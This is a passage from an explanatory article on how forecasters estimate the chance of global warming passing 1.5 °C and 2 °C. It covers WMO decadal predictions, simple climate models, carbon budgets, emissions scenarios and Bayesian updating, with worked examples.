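In Vera-Valdés and Kvist's results, the dates for crossing 1.5 °C have a late tail. The probability of having crossed rises from 1% to 50% in less than six years, but takes more than ten to rise from 50% to 99%. Much of this difference arises because the measured months are the same in every path. A 20-year mean centred on 2025 is already almost half measured, so the paths have had little room to spread out, whereas a mean centred on 2040 consists entirely of simulated months. For 2 °C, where the means include no measured months, the two intervals are nearly equal, at about 13 and 12 years. An uncertain rate of warming would have lengthened the second interval, so their similar length is a sign that the simulated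 rates vary little.

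## Five-year probabilities from climate models started from today's conditions

Vera-Valdés and Kvist simulated El Niño at random, but forecasters can predict it with some skill a year ahead, and the heat already in the ocean influences temperatures for longer than that. An initialised prediction uses this information by starting a climate model from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere and simulating the next five or ten years. The WMO's 91% chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C in 2026–2030 comes from 250 such runs.

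### From observations to a corrected forecast

Forecasters start each model from the latest observations of the atmosphere, oceans and land, and the model uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions will change. According to the Met Office's *Annual to Decadal Climate Update FAQs*, they do this many times with slightly different starting conditions. The small differences grow until the runs have different weather and eventually different El Niños. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run, called a member, has the same role as a path in a statistical simulation. Forecasters also set the same outside influences as in a long-term projection, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine particles in the air) and changes in the sun.

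Every model has its own preferred climate, a little warmer or cooler than the real one. A model started from observations drifts back towards that climate over the following years, and the drift can hide the warming. To measure it, forecasters run hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods made only with information available beforehand. They average a model's hindcasts separately for each lead time, the time since the start of the run, and subtract that average from the new forecast:

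temperature above 1850–1900 = forecast − hindcast average at the same lead time + offset

The offset converts the result from the hindcasts' reference period to 1850–1900.

Suppose a model forecasts 14.55 °C for the first year and 14.35 °C for the fifth, an apparent cooling of 0.20 °C. Its hindcasts average 13.90 °C in their first year and 13.60 °C in their fifth. Subtracting these averages from the forecasts leaves 0.65 and 0.75 °C, so the corrected forecast shows a warming of 0.10 °C. Adding the WMO's present offset of 0.88 °C gives 1.53 and 1.63 °C above 1850–1900.

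This correction assumes that a model drifts today as it did on average in the hindcasts, even though it now starts from a much warmer ocean. It also needs many hindcasts, which take a lot of computing time.

After each model is corrected separately, the WMO pools all the ensemble members and counts them equally. A centre that contributes more members therefore has more influence, whatever its past accuracy. The case for pooling is that forecasts from several models are generally more skilful and reliable than those from one, as Hermanson, Smith and colleagues (2022) note in *WMO Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update*. The mix of models changes from year to year because some centres take part only when their priorities and funding allow.

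Like the HadCRUT5 paths, members from the same model are not independent. The 2026 forecast used 250 members from 13 institutes, about 19 from each. If the outcomes of two members from the same institute had a correlation of just 0.2, the 250 members would be only as precise as about 54 independent ones, and the standard error of a 75% probability would be about six percentage points instead of three.

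Counting ensemble members gives imprecise probabilities for rare events. In 2025 the WMO gave a 1% chance of a year above 2 °C, which is two or three of its 220 members. In 2026 it gave less than 1%, which is at most two of 250, so a single member could account for the change. Fitting a curve to the members would make the estimate less sensitive to any one of them, but the probability of an extreme year would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

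The WMO's probability for 1.5 °C is a plain count, but for some other quantities the WMO uses the hindcasts to calibrate the probabilities it publishes. For example, it gives a calibrated 64% chance that the central tropical Pacific will be warmer than usual, relative to the rest of the tropics, over 2026–2030.

### The forecast for 2017–2021

Smith, Scaife and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 in *Predicted Chance That Global Warming Will Temporarily Exceed 1.5 °C*, which pooled nine prediction systems from Europe, North America and Japan. Most had hindcasts from about 1960. The Canadian system had one for every year from 1961, but the Swedish system had annual hindcasts only for 1992–2009, so its drift was harder to estimate. The researchers removed the drift from each month of each model's output, expressed the result relative to 1971–2000 and added an offset of 0.41 °C, calculated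 from three observational datasets.

They then counted the members with at least one month, or at least one calendar year, above 1.5 °C during the five years. For comparison, they made the same count with 38 climate models that had not started from observations:

| Event in 2017–2021 | Started from observations | Not started from observations |
|---|---|---|
| At least one month above 1.5 °C | 38% | 89% |
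| At least one year above 1.5 °C | 10% | 50% |
| Five-year mean above 1.5 °C | 0% | 23% |

The nine systems had at most 97 members in total for this forecast, so the 10% represents about ten simulated futures or fewer. The models also disagreed. Of the 20 Met Office members, 11 (55%) passed 1.5 °C, and Smith and colleagues map the warmest month of each. The share in the other systems together must have been about a third. The Met Office had twice as many members as most of the others, but giving it ten instead of 20 would have lowered the pooled figure only from 38% to about 36%.

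To exceed 1.5 °C, a year would have had to be 0.36 °C warmer than 2016, which followed one of the largest El Niños on record. Many of the Met Office ensemble members that passed the threshold did so during an El Niño. In others, Eurasia was unusually warm, which was linked to a positive Arctic Oscillation, a pattern of low pressure over the Arctic. Both patterns are strongest in the northern winter and spring, so Smith and colleagues expected the first crossings in those seasons.

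They also noted that a major volcanic eruption would cool the world for several years and make their probabilities too high. A natural swing towards warmth, or an error in how the models respond to aerosols, could make them too low.

A published probability can change later. The WMO's 2023 press release *Global temperatures set to reach new records in next five years* repeated the 10% figure for 2017–2021, but its *Global temperature is likely to exceed 1.5°C above pre-industrial level temporarily* (2024) gave 20% for the same period. The most likely explanation is that the WMO recalculated the old forecast with a newer baseline, so the 10% and the later figures do not form a consistent series.

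### Seven editions of the WMO update

The WMO has published a forecast of this kind every year since 2020, with the full version in the *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update*. It announced the first in *New climate predictions assess global temperatures in coming five years* (2020). The Met Office leads the work. The WMO still calculates the chance of a year above 1.5 °C as Smith and colleagues did, by counting ensemble members, according to a caption in the 2026 report.

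The fifth column below divides the chance that the five-year mean exceeds 1.5 °C by the chance that at least one of the five years does. The result is the share of futures with at least one year above 1.5 °C in which the five-year mean is also above it.

| Edition | Period | At least one year above 1.5 °C | Five-year mean above 1.5 °C | Mean above, if any year is | New record year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
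| WMO, 2020 | 2020–2024 | 20% | 3% | 15% | not given |
| WMO, 2021 | 2021–2025 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| WMO, 2022 | 2022–2026 | 48% | 10% | 21% | 93% |
| WMO, 2023 | 2023–2027 | 66% | 32% | 48% | 98% |
| WMO, 2024 | 2024–2028 | 80% | 47% | 59% | 86% |
| WMO, 2025 | 2025–2029 | 86% | 70% | 81% | 80% |
| WMO, 2026 | 2026–2030 | 91% | 75% | 82% | 86% |

In the 2020 forecast, a year above 1.5 °C would most likely have been isolated. In the 2026 forecast, the five-year average was also above 1.5 °C in about four out of five futures with such a year.

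The chance of a new record fell from 98% to 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the other probabilities rose, because the record had risen. It had stood since 2016, but 2023 and then 2024 were much warmer.

*Temporary exceedance of 1.5°C increasingly likely* (Madge, 2021), a Met Office announcement, attributes the first doubling, from 20% to 40%, mainly to a better temperature dataset for estimating the baseline. The 40% was approximate, since the WMO gave 44% in the body of the same report. The offset from 1850–1900 to 1981–2010 was 0.68 °C, but other datasets put it between 0.61 and 0.75 °C. Hermanson and colleagues calculate that varying the offset across this range alone changes the chance of a year above 1.5 °C from 25% to 65%.

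That is almost three percentage points for every hundredth of a degree, so even very small influences on temperature could matter. For example, the 2021 forecast did not include the effect of the COVID-19 lockdowns on emissions. The WMO estimated that cleaner air would probably add less than 0.05 °C to global temperature, but at that rate 0.05 °C would raise the probability by about 14 points.

The baseline is still a large source of uncertainty. The WMO now adds 0.88 °C to convert from 1991–2020, but accepts that the true value could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99 °C. By a rough calculation, the lowest offset would reduce the 75% chance that the five-year mean exceeds 1.5 °C to about 25%, and the highest would raise it to about 94%. This assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.12 °C, based on the published 90% range of 1.4 to 1.8 °C. The 75% chance then implies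 a centre of 1.58 °C, which drops to 1.42 °C with the lowest offset and rises to 1.69 °C with the highest. Both offsets are extremes, but the 75% figure alone does not show this uncertainty.

The chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C is less sensitive to the offset because, at 91%, it is already close to 100%. The chance of beating the record of 1.55 °C is 86%. Lowering the offset by 0.05 °C would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 1.50 °C to 1.55 °C, so it would reduce the 91% only to about 86%.

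The WMO used 0.88 °C in both 2022 and 2026, so a changing baseline cannot explain the rise since 2022. Over those four years, the predicted range for individual years rose by about 0.2 °C, from 1.1–1.7 °C to 1.3–1.9 °C. The increase in the probability for the five-year mean, from 10% to 75%, implies a similar shift. Four years of human-caused warming at the current rate would add only about 0.11 °C. Much of the rest probably came from the starting conditions, since the later forecasts began after the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024. Changes in the set of models may also have contributed.

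### Why the years rise and fall together

If the 91% and the 75% in the 2026 forecast come from the same members, then 75% of the members have a five-year mean above 1.5 °C, 16% have at least one year above 1.5 °C but a mean below it, and 9% have no year above it.

These shares would be impossible to reconcile with five independent, equally warm years. If each year had the same chance p of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the 91% would require

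1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.91, so p = 1 − 0.09^(1/5) = 0.38.

Each year would then be more likely to stay below 1.5 °C than to exceed it, and so would the five-year mean if the distribution is symmetrical. For a normal distribution, a 38% chance of exceeding the threshold puts it 0.30 standard deviations above the centre. Averaging five independent years divides the standard deviation by √5, so the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations above the centre of the five-year mean's distribution. The mean would have a 25% chance of exceeding 1.5 °C, but the WMO's figure is 75%.

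The published percentages make sense if the years are correlated. A simple way to represent this is to split each year's departure from the central forecast into a part that all five years share and a part of its own:

Tᵢ = m + s(√r · Z + √(1 − r) · eᵢ)

Here m is the central forecast, s is the standard deviation of a single year, Z is the shared part, eᵢ is the part that belongs to year i, and r is the correlation between any two years. Z and eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. With the chance for the five-year mean fixed at 75%, the model gives the following results:

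| Correlation between years | Chance that a given year is above 1.5 °C | Chance that at least one of the five is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |

A correlation of about 0.7 reproduces both of the WMO's figures. The chance that a typical year exceeds the threshold is then 72%, almost twice the 38% it would be if the years were independent. In the real forecast, the chance differs from year to year because the world is warming and an El Niño makes some years warmer than others. Allowing for these differences raises the chance that at least one year exceeds the threshold, so the correlation would have to be higher still to keep that chance at 91%.

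Only part of this correlation in the ensemble comes from the climate. An ocean that starts warm can stay warm for years, which links the years within a member. Some of the correlation also comes from differences in how fast the models warm, because a model that warms too fast will tend to be too warm in all five years.

The first year's temperature therefore helps predict the other four. A warm 2026 makes a high five-year mean more likely because it counts towards the mean and because it suggests that the warmer ensemble members are more accurate. The second effect is weaker if El Niño causes the warmth, which may then be gone within a year or two.

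### How long the starting state helps

Hindcasts measure how much starting from observations improves a model's forecasts. Smith and colleagues compared the typical error in annual global temperature between hindcasts that started from observations and hindcasts that did not. Starting from observations reduced the error in all five years of the forecast, and the improvement was statistically significant in the first four.

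El Niño can explain only the early part of that advantage. The WMO rates its forecasts of the tropical Pacific in winter as having medium skill one year ahead (a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 between hindcasts and observations) and low skill two years ahead (0.2 to 0.4). For a slower pattern of Pacific warming and cooling, the WMO's 2021 report showed no significant skill beyond two years.

Most of the later advantage probably comes from the ocean's heat and from starting at the right overall temperature. Hermanson and colleagues identify the ocean as the most important part of the starting state over these periods. The forecast for 2017–2021 shows the value of starting at the right temperature. The models that did not start from observations were matched to them only in their average for 1971–2000. If a model warmed too fast after that, its error could grow for decades, and by 2017 these models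 as a group were too warm. The initialised models started again from observed conditions. Some of the reduction from 50% to 10% must come from this correction, and a forecaster could get part of it with less computing by matching ordinary projections to recent temperatures.

Starting from observations only partly removed the problem. Surface warming slowed between 1998 and 2012, and the initialised hindcasts for those years were cooler than the other simulations but still warmer than the real world. Smith and colleagues could not determine how much of the mismatch came from natural variability and how much from errors in the models or in the influences prescribed to them. They warned that their forecast might have overestimated the chance of passing 1.5 °C for the same reason. No year from 2017 to 2021 passed 1.5 °C.

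Current models are also known to underestimate some predictable climate signals. Averaging a large ensemble makes such a signal easier to detect, but Hermanson and colleagues point out that the signal will still be too small.

The 2026 forecast shows how a starting state can help. The WMO's report gives the starting dates as 1 November 2024 or 1 January 2025, the same as in the previous edition. These dates are almost certainly left over from the 2025 edition, because the WMO's forecasting centre starts its predictions at the end of the year before publication. The models therefore probably started in late 2025 or on 1 January 2026, when the tropical Pacific was in a La Niña. On average they still predicted El Niño conditions for the following winter, and a very strong El Niño had developed by November. The prediction of its strength was much less certain, with a spread between members of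 about ±0.5 °C in the Pacific index.

The timing of El Niño affects which year is most likely to set a record. Hermanson, the report's lead author, said in the WMO's announcement that an El Niño at the end of 2026 would increase the chance of a record in 2027. The models also gave some indication of a warm Pacific in the winter of 2027–28, but their skill is low that far ahead.

Over ten years, the starting state makes less difference overall. The WMO finds that its temperature predictions for 2026–2035 are similar to ordinary climate projections, although warmer in some regions, including the Amazon and North Africa, and cooler in others, such as the eastern tropical Pacific. The comparison is approximate because the periods and models differ.

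The ten-year forecasts can also supply the missing half of Betts and colleagues' 20-year average. The WMO used them this way in its 2025 report and estimated long-term warming in 2024 at 1.44 °C, with a 90% range of 1.22 to 1.54 °C. The range extends further below the central estimate than above it, possibly because the WMO's range for the baseline offset does too. If 1.44 °C is the median and the upper half of the distribution is normal, the chance that long-term warming had already passed 1.5 °C is about 16%, almost the same as the 17% implied by Thorne and colleagues' estimate.

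## Probabilities to 2100 and their dependence on emissions

The present state of the ocean helps to forecast the temperature in 2028 but hardly helps for 2090. The temperature by then depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted and how strongly the climate responds. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes grows nearly in proportion to the total emitted, by about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

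The world emits about 42 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year. Emissions at that level until 2100 would add about 1.4 °C of warming, while a steady decline to zero by 2050 would add about 0.2 °C. Uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes matters about as much, since the likely range with constant emissions is 0.9 to 2.0 °C.

Forecasters can't predict emissions from physics, because emissions depend on policy, technology and economic growth. Most therefore choose an emissions scenario s and calculate the probability that temperature T exceeds a limit c under that scenario, P(T > c | s).

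### One emissions scenario, many parameter sets

Researchers usually make this calculation with a simple climate model, most often MAGICC or FaIR. Both calculate temperature from emissions in much the same steps as Bennedsen and colleagues' model, but they include many more gases, as well as aerosols. They leave out weather and geography, so they need very little computing time.

Researchers first draw many sets of parameter values. Each set specifies, among other things, the climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂), how fast heat moves into the deep ocean, how much aerosols cool the planet and how much CO₂ the land and ocean absorb. Researchers run the model with each set using historical emissions, compare the results with observations, and discard the sets that fit badly or give them less weight. They also adjust the selection to match ranges that the IPCC has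 assessed from several kinds of evidence. For climate sensitivity, the IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. For its 2022 report on emission cuts, the IPCC used 600 parameter sets in MAGICC and 2,237 in FaIR.

All the remaining sets then receive the same future emissions. Researchers record the peak warming in each run, or the warming in 2100, and calculate

P(T > c | s) = Σ wᵢ · I(Tᵢ > c) / Σ wᵢ,

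where Tᵢ is the warming with set i, wᵢ is the weight of that set, and I is 1 if the warming exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, this is simply the share of runs above the limit.

In the following invented example, observed warming is 1.25 °C with a standard error of 0.10 °C. Each weight is exp(−z²/2), where z is the difference between simulated and observed warming, in standard errors.

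| Set | Simulated past warming (°C) | Weight | Peak warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| D | 1.30 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| E | 1.47 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| F | 1.50 | 0.04 | 2.7 |

Three of the six sets exceed 2 °C, so equal weights give a probability of 50%. The weights in the table reduce it to 32%. Discarding every set more than two standard errors from the observed warming removes E and F. One of the remaining four sets exceeds 2 °C, which gives a probability of 25%. Weighting and discarding are both reasonable ways to use the observed warming.

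Past warming is a weaker test than it seems, because a parameter set with high climate sensitivity can still match it if strong aerosol cooling offsets part of the warming. A model with such parameters will project rapid warming as countries clean up their air. This is one reason researchers also compare models with observations other than the temperature record.

Lamboll and Rogelj (2026), in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C*, show how the results depend on calibration. For emissions scenarios with a given chance of staying below 2 °C, they calculate the median peak warming:

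| Model and state of knowledge | 66% chance | 83% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICC, 2013–2014 | 1.827 °C | 1.631 °C | 1.537 °C |
| FaIR, 2013–2014 | 1.844 °C | 1.653 °C | 1.546 °C |
| MAGICC, 2021–2022 | 1.852 °C | 1.666 °C | 1.574 °C |
| FaIR, 2021–2022 | 1.851 °C | 1.670 °C | 1.576 °C |

With the newer calibrations, a 66% chance of staying below the limit requires a median about 0.15 °C below it, and a 90% chance requires about 0.43 °C. If the distribution is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 0.35 °C, ten times that of Hausfather's July forecast for 2026. A shift of 0.01 °C therefore changes the probability by about one percentage point, compared with ten for the 2026 forecast.

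Recalibration has had a modest effect. In MAGICC, a scenario with a median peak of 1.63 °C had an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C under the old calibration and has about 86% under the new one. The new calibration has less uncertainty, but the set of scenarios also changed between the two calculations. The newer versions of FaIR and MAGICC agree to within 0.004 °C, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because researchers calibrated both to the same IPCC assessment and an error there would affect both.

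### Complex models that warm too fast

Complex climate models simulate winds, clouds and ocean currents in three dimensions. They take too much computing time for researchers to run thousands of versions and keep the best. Researchers instead use a few dozen models from institutes around the world, and the simplest way to get a probability from them is to give each model equal weight.

That approach worked poorly with the models available for the IPCC's 2021 report. Their climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and several were above 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's 90% range. Many of the models that projected the fastest warming also simulated more warming in recent decades than was observed. The IPCC therefore based its temperature projections on a combination of the models, observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity.

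Weighting is another solution. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, give model i a weight proportional to

exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)).

Dᵢ measures the model's distance from observations, and Sᵢⱼ measures its distance from each other model j. The two σ values set how strictly the method penalises poor performance and similarity. A model that fits observations badly has a small numerator, which lowers its weight. Near-copies of the same model have large denominators, so the weight is divided among them.

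Weighting the models lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C in a very high emissions scenario, and from 1.1 to 1.0 °C in a low one. The smaller change has more effect on the probability of exceeding 2 °C because the low scenario ends close to that limit. Adding the 0.85 °C of warming before 1995–2014 gives a total of 1.95 °C without weighting and 1.85 °C with it. Weighting also made the likely range about a quarter narrower. If the projections are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding 2 °C in the low scenario falls from about 46% to 34%. In the very high scenario, projected warming is so far above 2 °C that weighting hardly changes the probability.

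Discarding the fast-warming models altogether assigns a probability of zero to a very high climate sensitivity, which is unlikely but not impossible. Giving these models a small weight instead keeps that possibility in the calculation.

### From a probability to a carbon budget

A government with a temperature target needs the reverse calculation: how much CO₂ can the world still emit and have a given chance of staying below the limit? This amount is the remaining carbon budget. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, update it every year with the IPCC's methods. If no further warming follows once CO₂ emissions stop, the budget is

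B = (T_limit − T_past − T_other) / R − E.

T_past is human-caused warming in 2016–2025, which was 1.24 °C. T_other is the further warming expected from aerosols and gases other than CO₂, which is 0.10 °C in the calculation for 1.5 °C. R is the warming per tonne of CO₂. E is the CO₂ emitted since the middle of that decade, 213 billion tonnes, plus 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

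For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, R is set to its median, 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The remaining 0.16 °C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, and subtracting 220 leaves about 140. The published figure is 130, probably because the full calculation uses unrounded inputs. A higher chance requires a higher R, so that the budget is small enough even if the climate responds strongly. An 83% chance corresponds to an R of about 0.64, which gives 250 − 220 = 30 billion tonnes.

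The budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes of CO₂, are:

| Limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7 °C | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2 °C | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

At emissions of 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the carbon budget for an 83% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C ran out in September 2026, and the budget of 130 billion tonnes for an even chance will last until early 2029. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) also used the 130 billion tonne figure in a report that found no realistic way to avoid exceeding 1.5 °C, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

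The budgets also provide a quick estimate of the chance of staying below a given temperature for any emissions total. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero by the end of 2050, the total would be about 525 billion tonnes. Forster and colleagues give 480 billion tonnes for a 10% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, so the chance with this larger total would be less than 10%. The chance of staying below 1.7 °C would be slightly under 50%, and the chance of staying below 2 °C would be over 90%.

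These probabilities include only the uncertainty in R. The range for past human-caused warming is 1.0 to 1.5 °C, and an error of 0.1 °C changes the even-chance budget by about 220 billion tonnes, more than the entire budget for 1.5 °C. The calculation also assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by 20% and sulphur dioxide by 80%. Depending on how much non-CO₂ emissions fall, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower.

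An "83% chance" in the table therefore means 83% if everything except R takes its central value. When Forster and colleagues include more uncertainties, some budgets for low limits and high probabilities become negative. If a budget is negative, the world is already committed to passing the limit and could return below it only by removing CO₂ from the air.

Carbon budgets also shrink for reasons other than emissions. In 2021 the IPCC's budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C was 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020. It has since fallen by 370 billion tonnes, and emissions account for about 250 billion of that. Most of the rest of the fall came from researchers raising their estimate of the warming that cleaner air will cause.

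### The chances under current policies and pledges

UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* applies the conditional method to what governments are doing and promising. Each headline figure is the temperature that corresponds to a fixed probability. The figure for current policies in the October 2026 edition is 2.8 °C. Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that warming has a 66% chance of not exceeding this level by 2100. The chance of more than 3.4 °C is 10%.

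Converting these figures into a chance of staying below 2 °C requires assuming a shape for the distribution. A normal curve through the two points has a median of 2.5 °C, with a 23% chance of less than 2 °C and a 7% chance of less than 1.5 °C. The 7% figure is not believable, because human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C by 2025 and current policies do not stop it. A more realistic curve starts at 1.37 °C and has a long upper tail. If the additional warming follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of staying below 2 °C is about 5%, and the chance of staying below 1.5 °C is practically zero. Rounding in the published temperatures alone means that the 5% could be anywhere from 2 to 11%.

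Countries' pledges to cut emissions improve the odds only a little. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that they would lead to 2.6 °C of warming. If this is also a 66% level and the distribution has the same shape, the chance of staying below 2 °C is about 11%. The previous edition, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), gave a lower estimate of 2.3 to 2.5 °C for the pledges.

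The outlook is much better if governments also meet their longer-term net-zero targets. In the 2025 edition, meeting them gave a 21% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, and a 66% chance of staying below 1.9 °C. If both figures describe the same measure of warming, the chance of staying below 2 °C was a little over 70%. The difference between this and 11% comes almost entirely from pledges about the distant future.

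The 2026 edition also includes a scenario with the lowest peak that UNEP considers achievable. According to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), this scenario has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5 °C or below by 2100. Its probability of meeting the 1.5 °C limit is therefore about 50% if judged by the temperature in 2100, but almost zero if judged by peak warming.

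The return depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would cool the planet by about 0.14 °C if removals cool as much as emissions warm. Forster and colleagues consider this symmetry likely for small removals but less reliable for large ones. The scenario also requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, whereas Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

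Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a group that analyses national climate policies, gives a central estimate of 2.7 °C for current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. UNEP's figures imply a slightly cooler centre of 2.5 to 2.6 °C, although its headline figure, which is not a central estimate, is 2.8 °C. Part of the difference may come from how each group extends emissions to 2100, because few laws or pledges specify them beyond mid-century.

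### Whether emissions should have probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without stating how likely any of them was. The next year, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100 across these scenarios. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers could not judge the seriousness of 5.8 °C without knowing how likely it was. He argued that if the experts declined to give probabilities, policymakers would supply their own, with less knowledge and probably without stating their assumptions.

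Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but that future emissions depend on human choices, which are not random variables, and that history cannot be repeated to measure how often a scenario occurs. In their view, assigning probabilities to scenarios would make expert opinion look like scientific measurement.

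The arithmetic favours Schneider on one point. Someone who wants a single probability of exceeding a limit has to combine the scenarios somehow:

P(T > c) = Σ P(s) · P(T > c | s).

Under Forster and colleagues' carbon budgets, scenarios with total emissions from 2026 of 690, 1,050 and 1,800 billion tonnes of CO₂ have a 17%, 50% and 83% chance, respectively, of exceeding 2 °C. Averaging these chances gives 50%, which treats the three scenarios as equally likely. Giving the scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would lower the result to 34%, and reversing those probabilities would raise it to 67%. Averaging only the two lower scenarios would also give 34%, so the choice of scenarios to publish affects the answer even if nobody mentions probabilities.

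In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues call equal weighting problematic in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements* (2021), because scenario designers try to cover the plausible range rather than sample it evenly.

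Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about repetition is less persuasive than their point about choice. A probability can also express a degree of belief about an event that happens once, and researchers routinely give climate sensitivity a probability distribution even though it has only one true value. Choice matters because governments may respond to a forecast of high emissions by cutting them, and a government deciding on its own emissions gains little from a probability that already includes a guess about its decision. It needs conditional probabilities, which give the chance of crossing the threshold under each option.

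A city designing a sea wall, by contrast, has almost no influence on global emissions and must build for whatever happens. Its engineers would therefore find a probability across all emissions scenarios more useful, provided someone can estimate it well.

### Attempts at a single probability

Adrian Raftery and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017). They split emissions into three factors:

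emissions = population × economic output per person × CO₂ per unit of output.

"Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely" (Raftery et al., 2017) fitted statistical models to each country's record for 1960–2010, simulated population, GDP per person and carbon intensity to 2100, and converted the resulting emissions into warming. The median warming by 2100 was 3.2 °C, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9 °C. The chance of staying below 2 °C was 5%, and the chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 1%.

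The forecast allowed for some climate policy, because the past data already reflected some. But it assumed that future changes would resemble those of 1960–2010. The objection about human choices is strong here, because the Paris Agreement and the collapse in the price of solar power came after that period, and a model fitted to it can allow for such events only by having a wide enough spread.

Peiran Liu and Raftery updated the forecast in 2021 with data to 2015, and the median fell to 2.8 °C. The chance of staying below 2 °C on current trends was again 5%. It rose to 26% if every country met its pledge for 2030 and continued to cut emissions at the same rate afterwards, and was 18% if the United States alone missed its pledge. These conditional results are more useful than the 5% to a government considering its options.

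Srikrishnan and colleagues, who first released their model in 2019, tried to represent the causes of emissions more directly. In their model, population and the economy influence each other, and four kinds of technology replace one another over time: pre-industrial, coal-like, oil- and gas-like, and carbon-free. They estimated the parameters from long historical records and from expert judgements about economic growth and emissions in 2100.

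Their likely range for fossil CO₂ emissions in 2018–2100 is 700 to 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon, with a median of about 1,200. (One tonne of carbon makes 3.7 tonnes of CO₂.) SSP5-8.5, the very high scenario that many impact studies use, totals about 2,100 billion tonnes, and they put the chance of exceeding that at less than 1%. That probability depends partly on the model's structure, which does not let coal regain the larger share of the energy supply that it has in SSP5-8.5.

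The model's probabilities also assume no climate policy beyond what already existed and no technology for removing CO₂ from the air. The most important parameter is the year in which carbon-free technology reaches half of its eventual share. The transition has barely begun, so there is little historical data for estimating that year, and the result depends heavily on prior beliefs. In the standard version, the prior puts the most probable year at 2100, with a 2.5% chance that it comes before 2050.

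Liu and Raftery's median for 2015–2100 is much lower, at about 850 billion tonnes of carbon. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂, the gap between the two medians corresponds to about 0.6 °C of warming. Srikrishnan and colleagues expect slower economic growth, 1.2% per person per year against 1.8%, which on its own would lower emissions. But they also expect CO₂ per unit of output to fall more slowly, by 1.0% a year against 1.9%, and this raises emissions by more than the slower growth lowers them.

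Recent trends give mixed evidence about which forecast is closer. If fossil CO₂ emissions were at their 2025 level in every year from 2018 to 2100, they would total about 880 billion tonnes of carbon. To reach Srikrishnan and colleagues' median, they would have to grow by about 0.7% a year until 2100. Total greenhouse gas emissions grew by 0.8% a year over the past decade, which favours the higher forecast. But UNEP reports that solar and wind power have continually exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago.

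## Updating the probability as data arrive

A forecast for 2100 barely changes from one month to the next, but the odds for the current calendar year can change by tens of percentage points. Berkeley Earth, a US research group that maintains one of the main temperature datasets, raised its estimate of the chance that 2026 would become the warmest year on record from 12% in its update for June to 69% a month later.

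The forecast probability can change for three reasons. New measurements arrive, so the forecaster knows more of the year's temperatures. Forecasts of something that drives global temperature, mostly El Niño in 2026, may change. The forecaster may also change the method. Only the first two reflect new information about the climate, but a published series of probabilities includes changes from all three.

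### Bayes' rule and the simpler rerun

Probability theory has a standard formula for learning from data, Bayes' rule. If H is an event, such as a record year, and D is the new data, then

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D).

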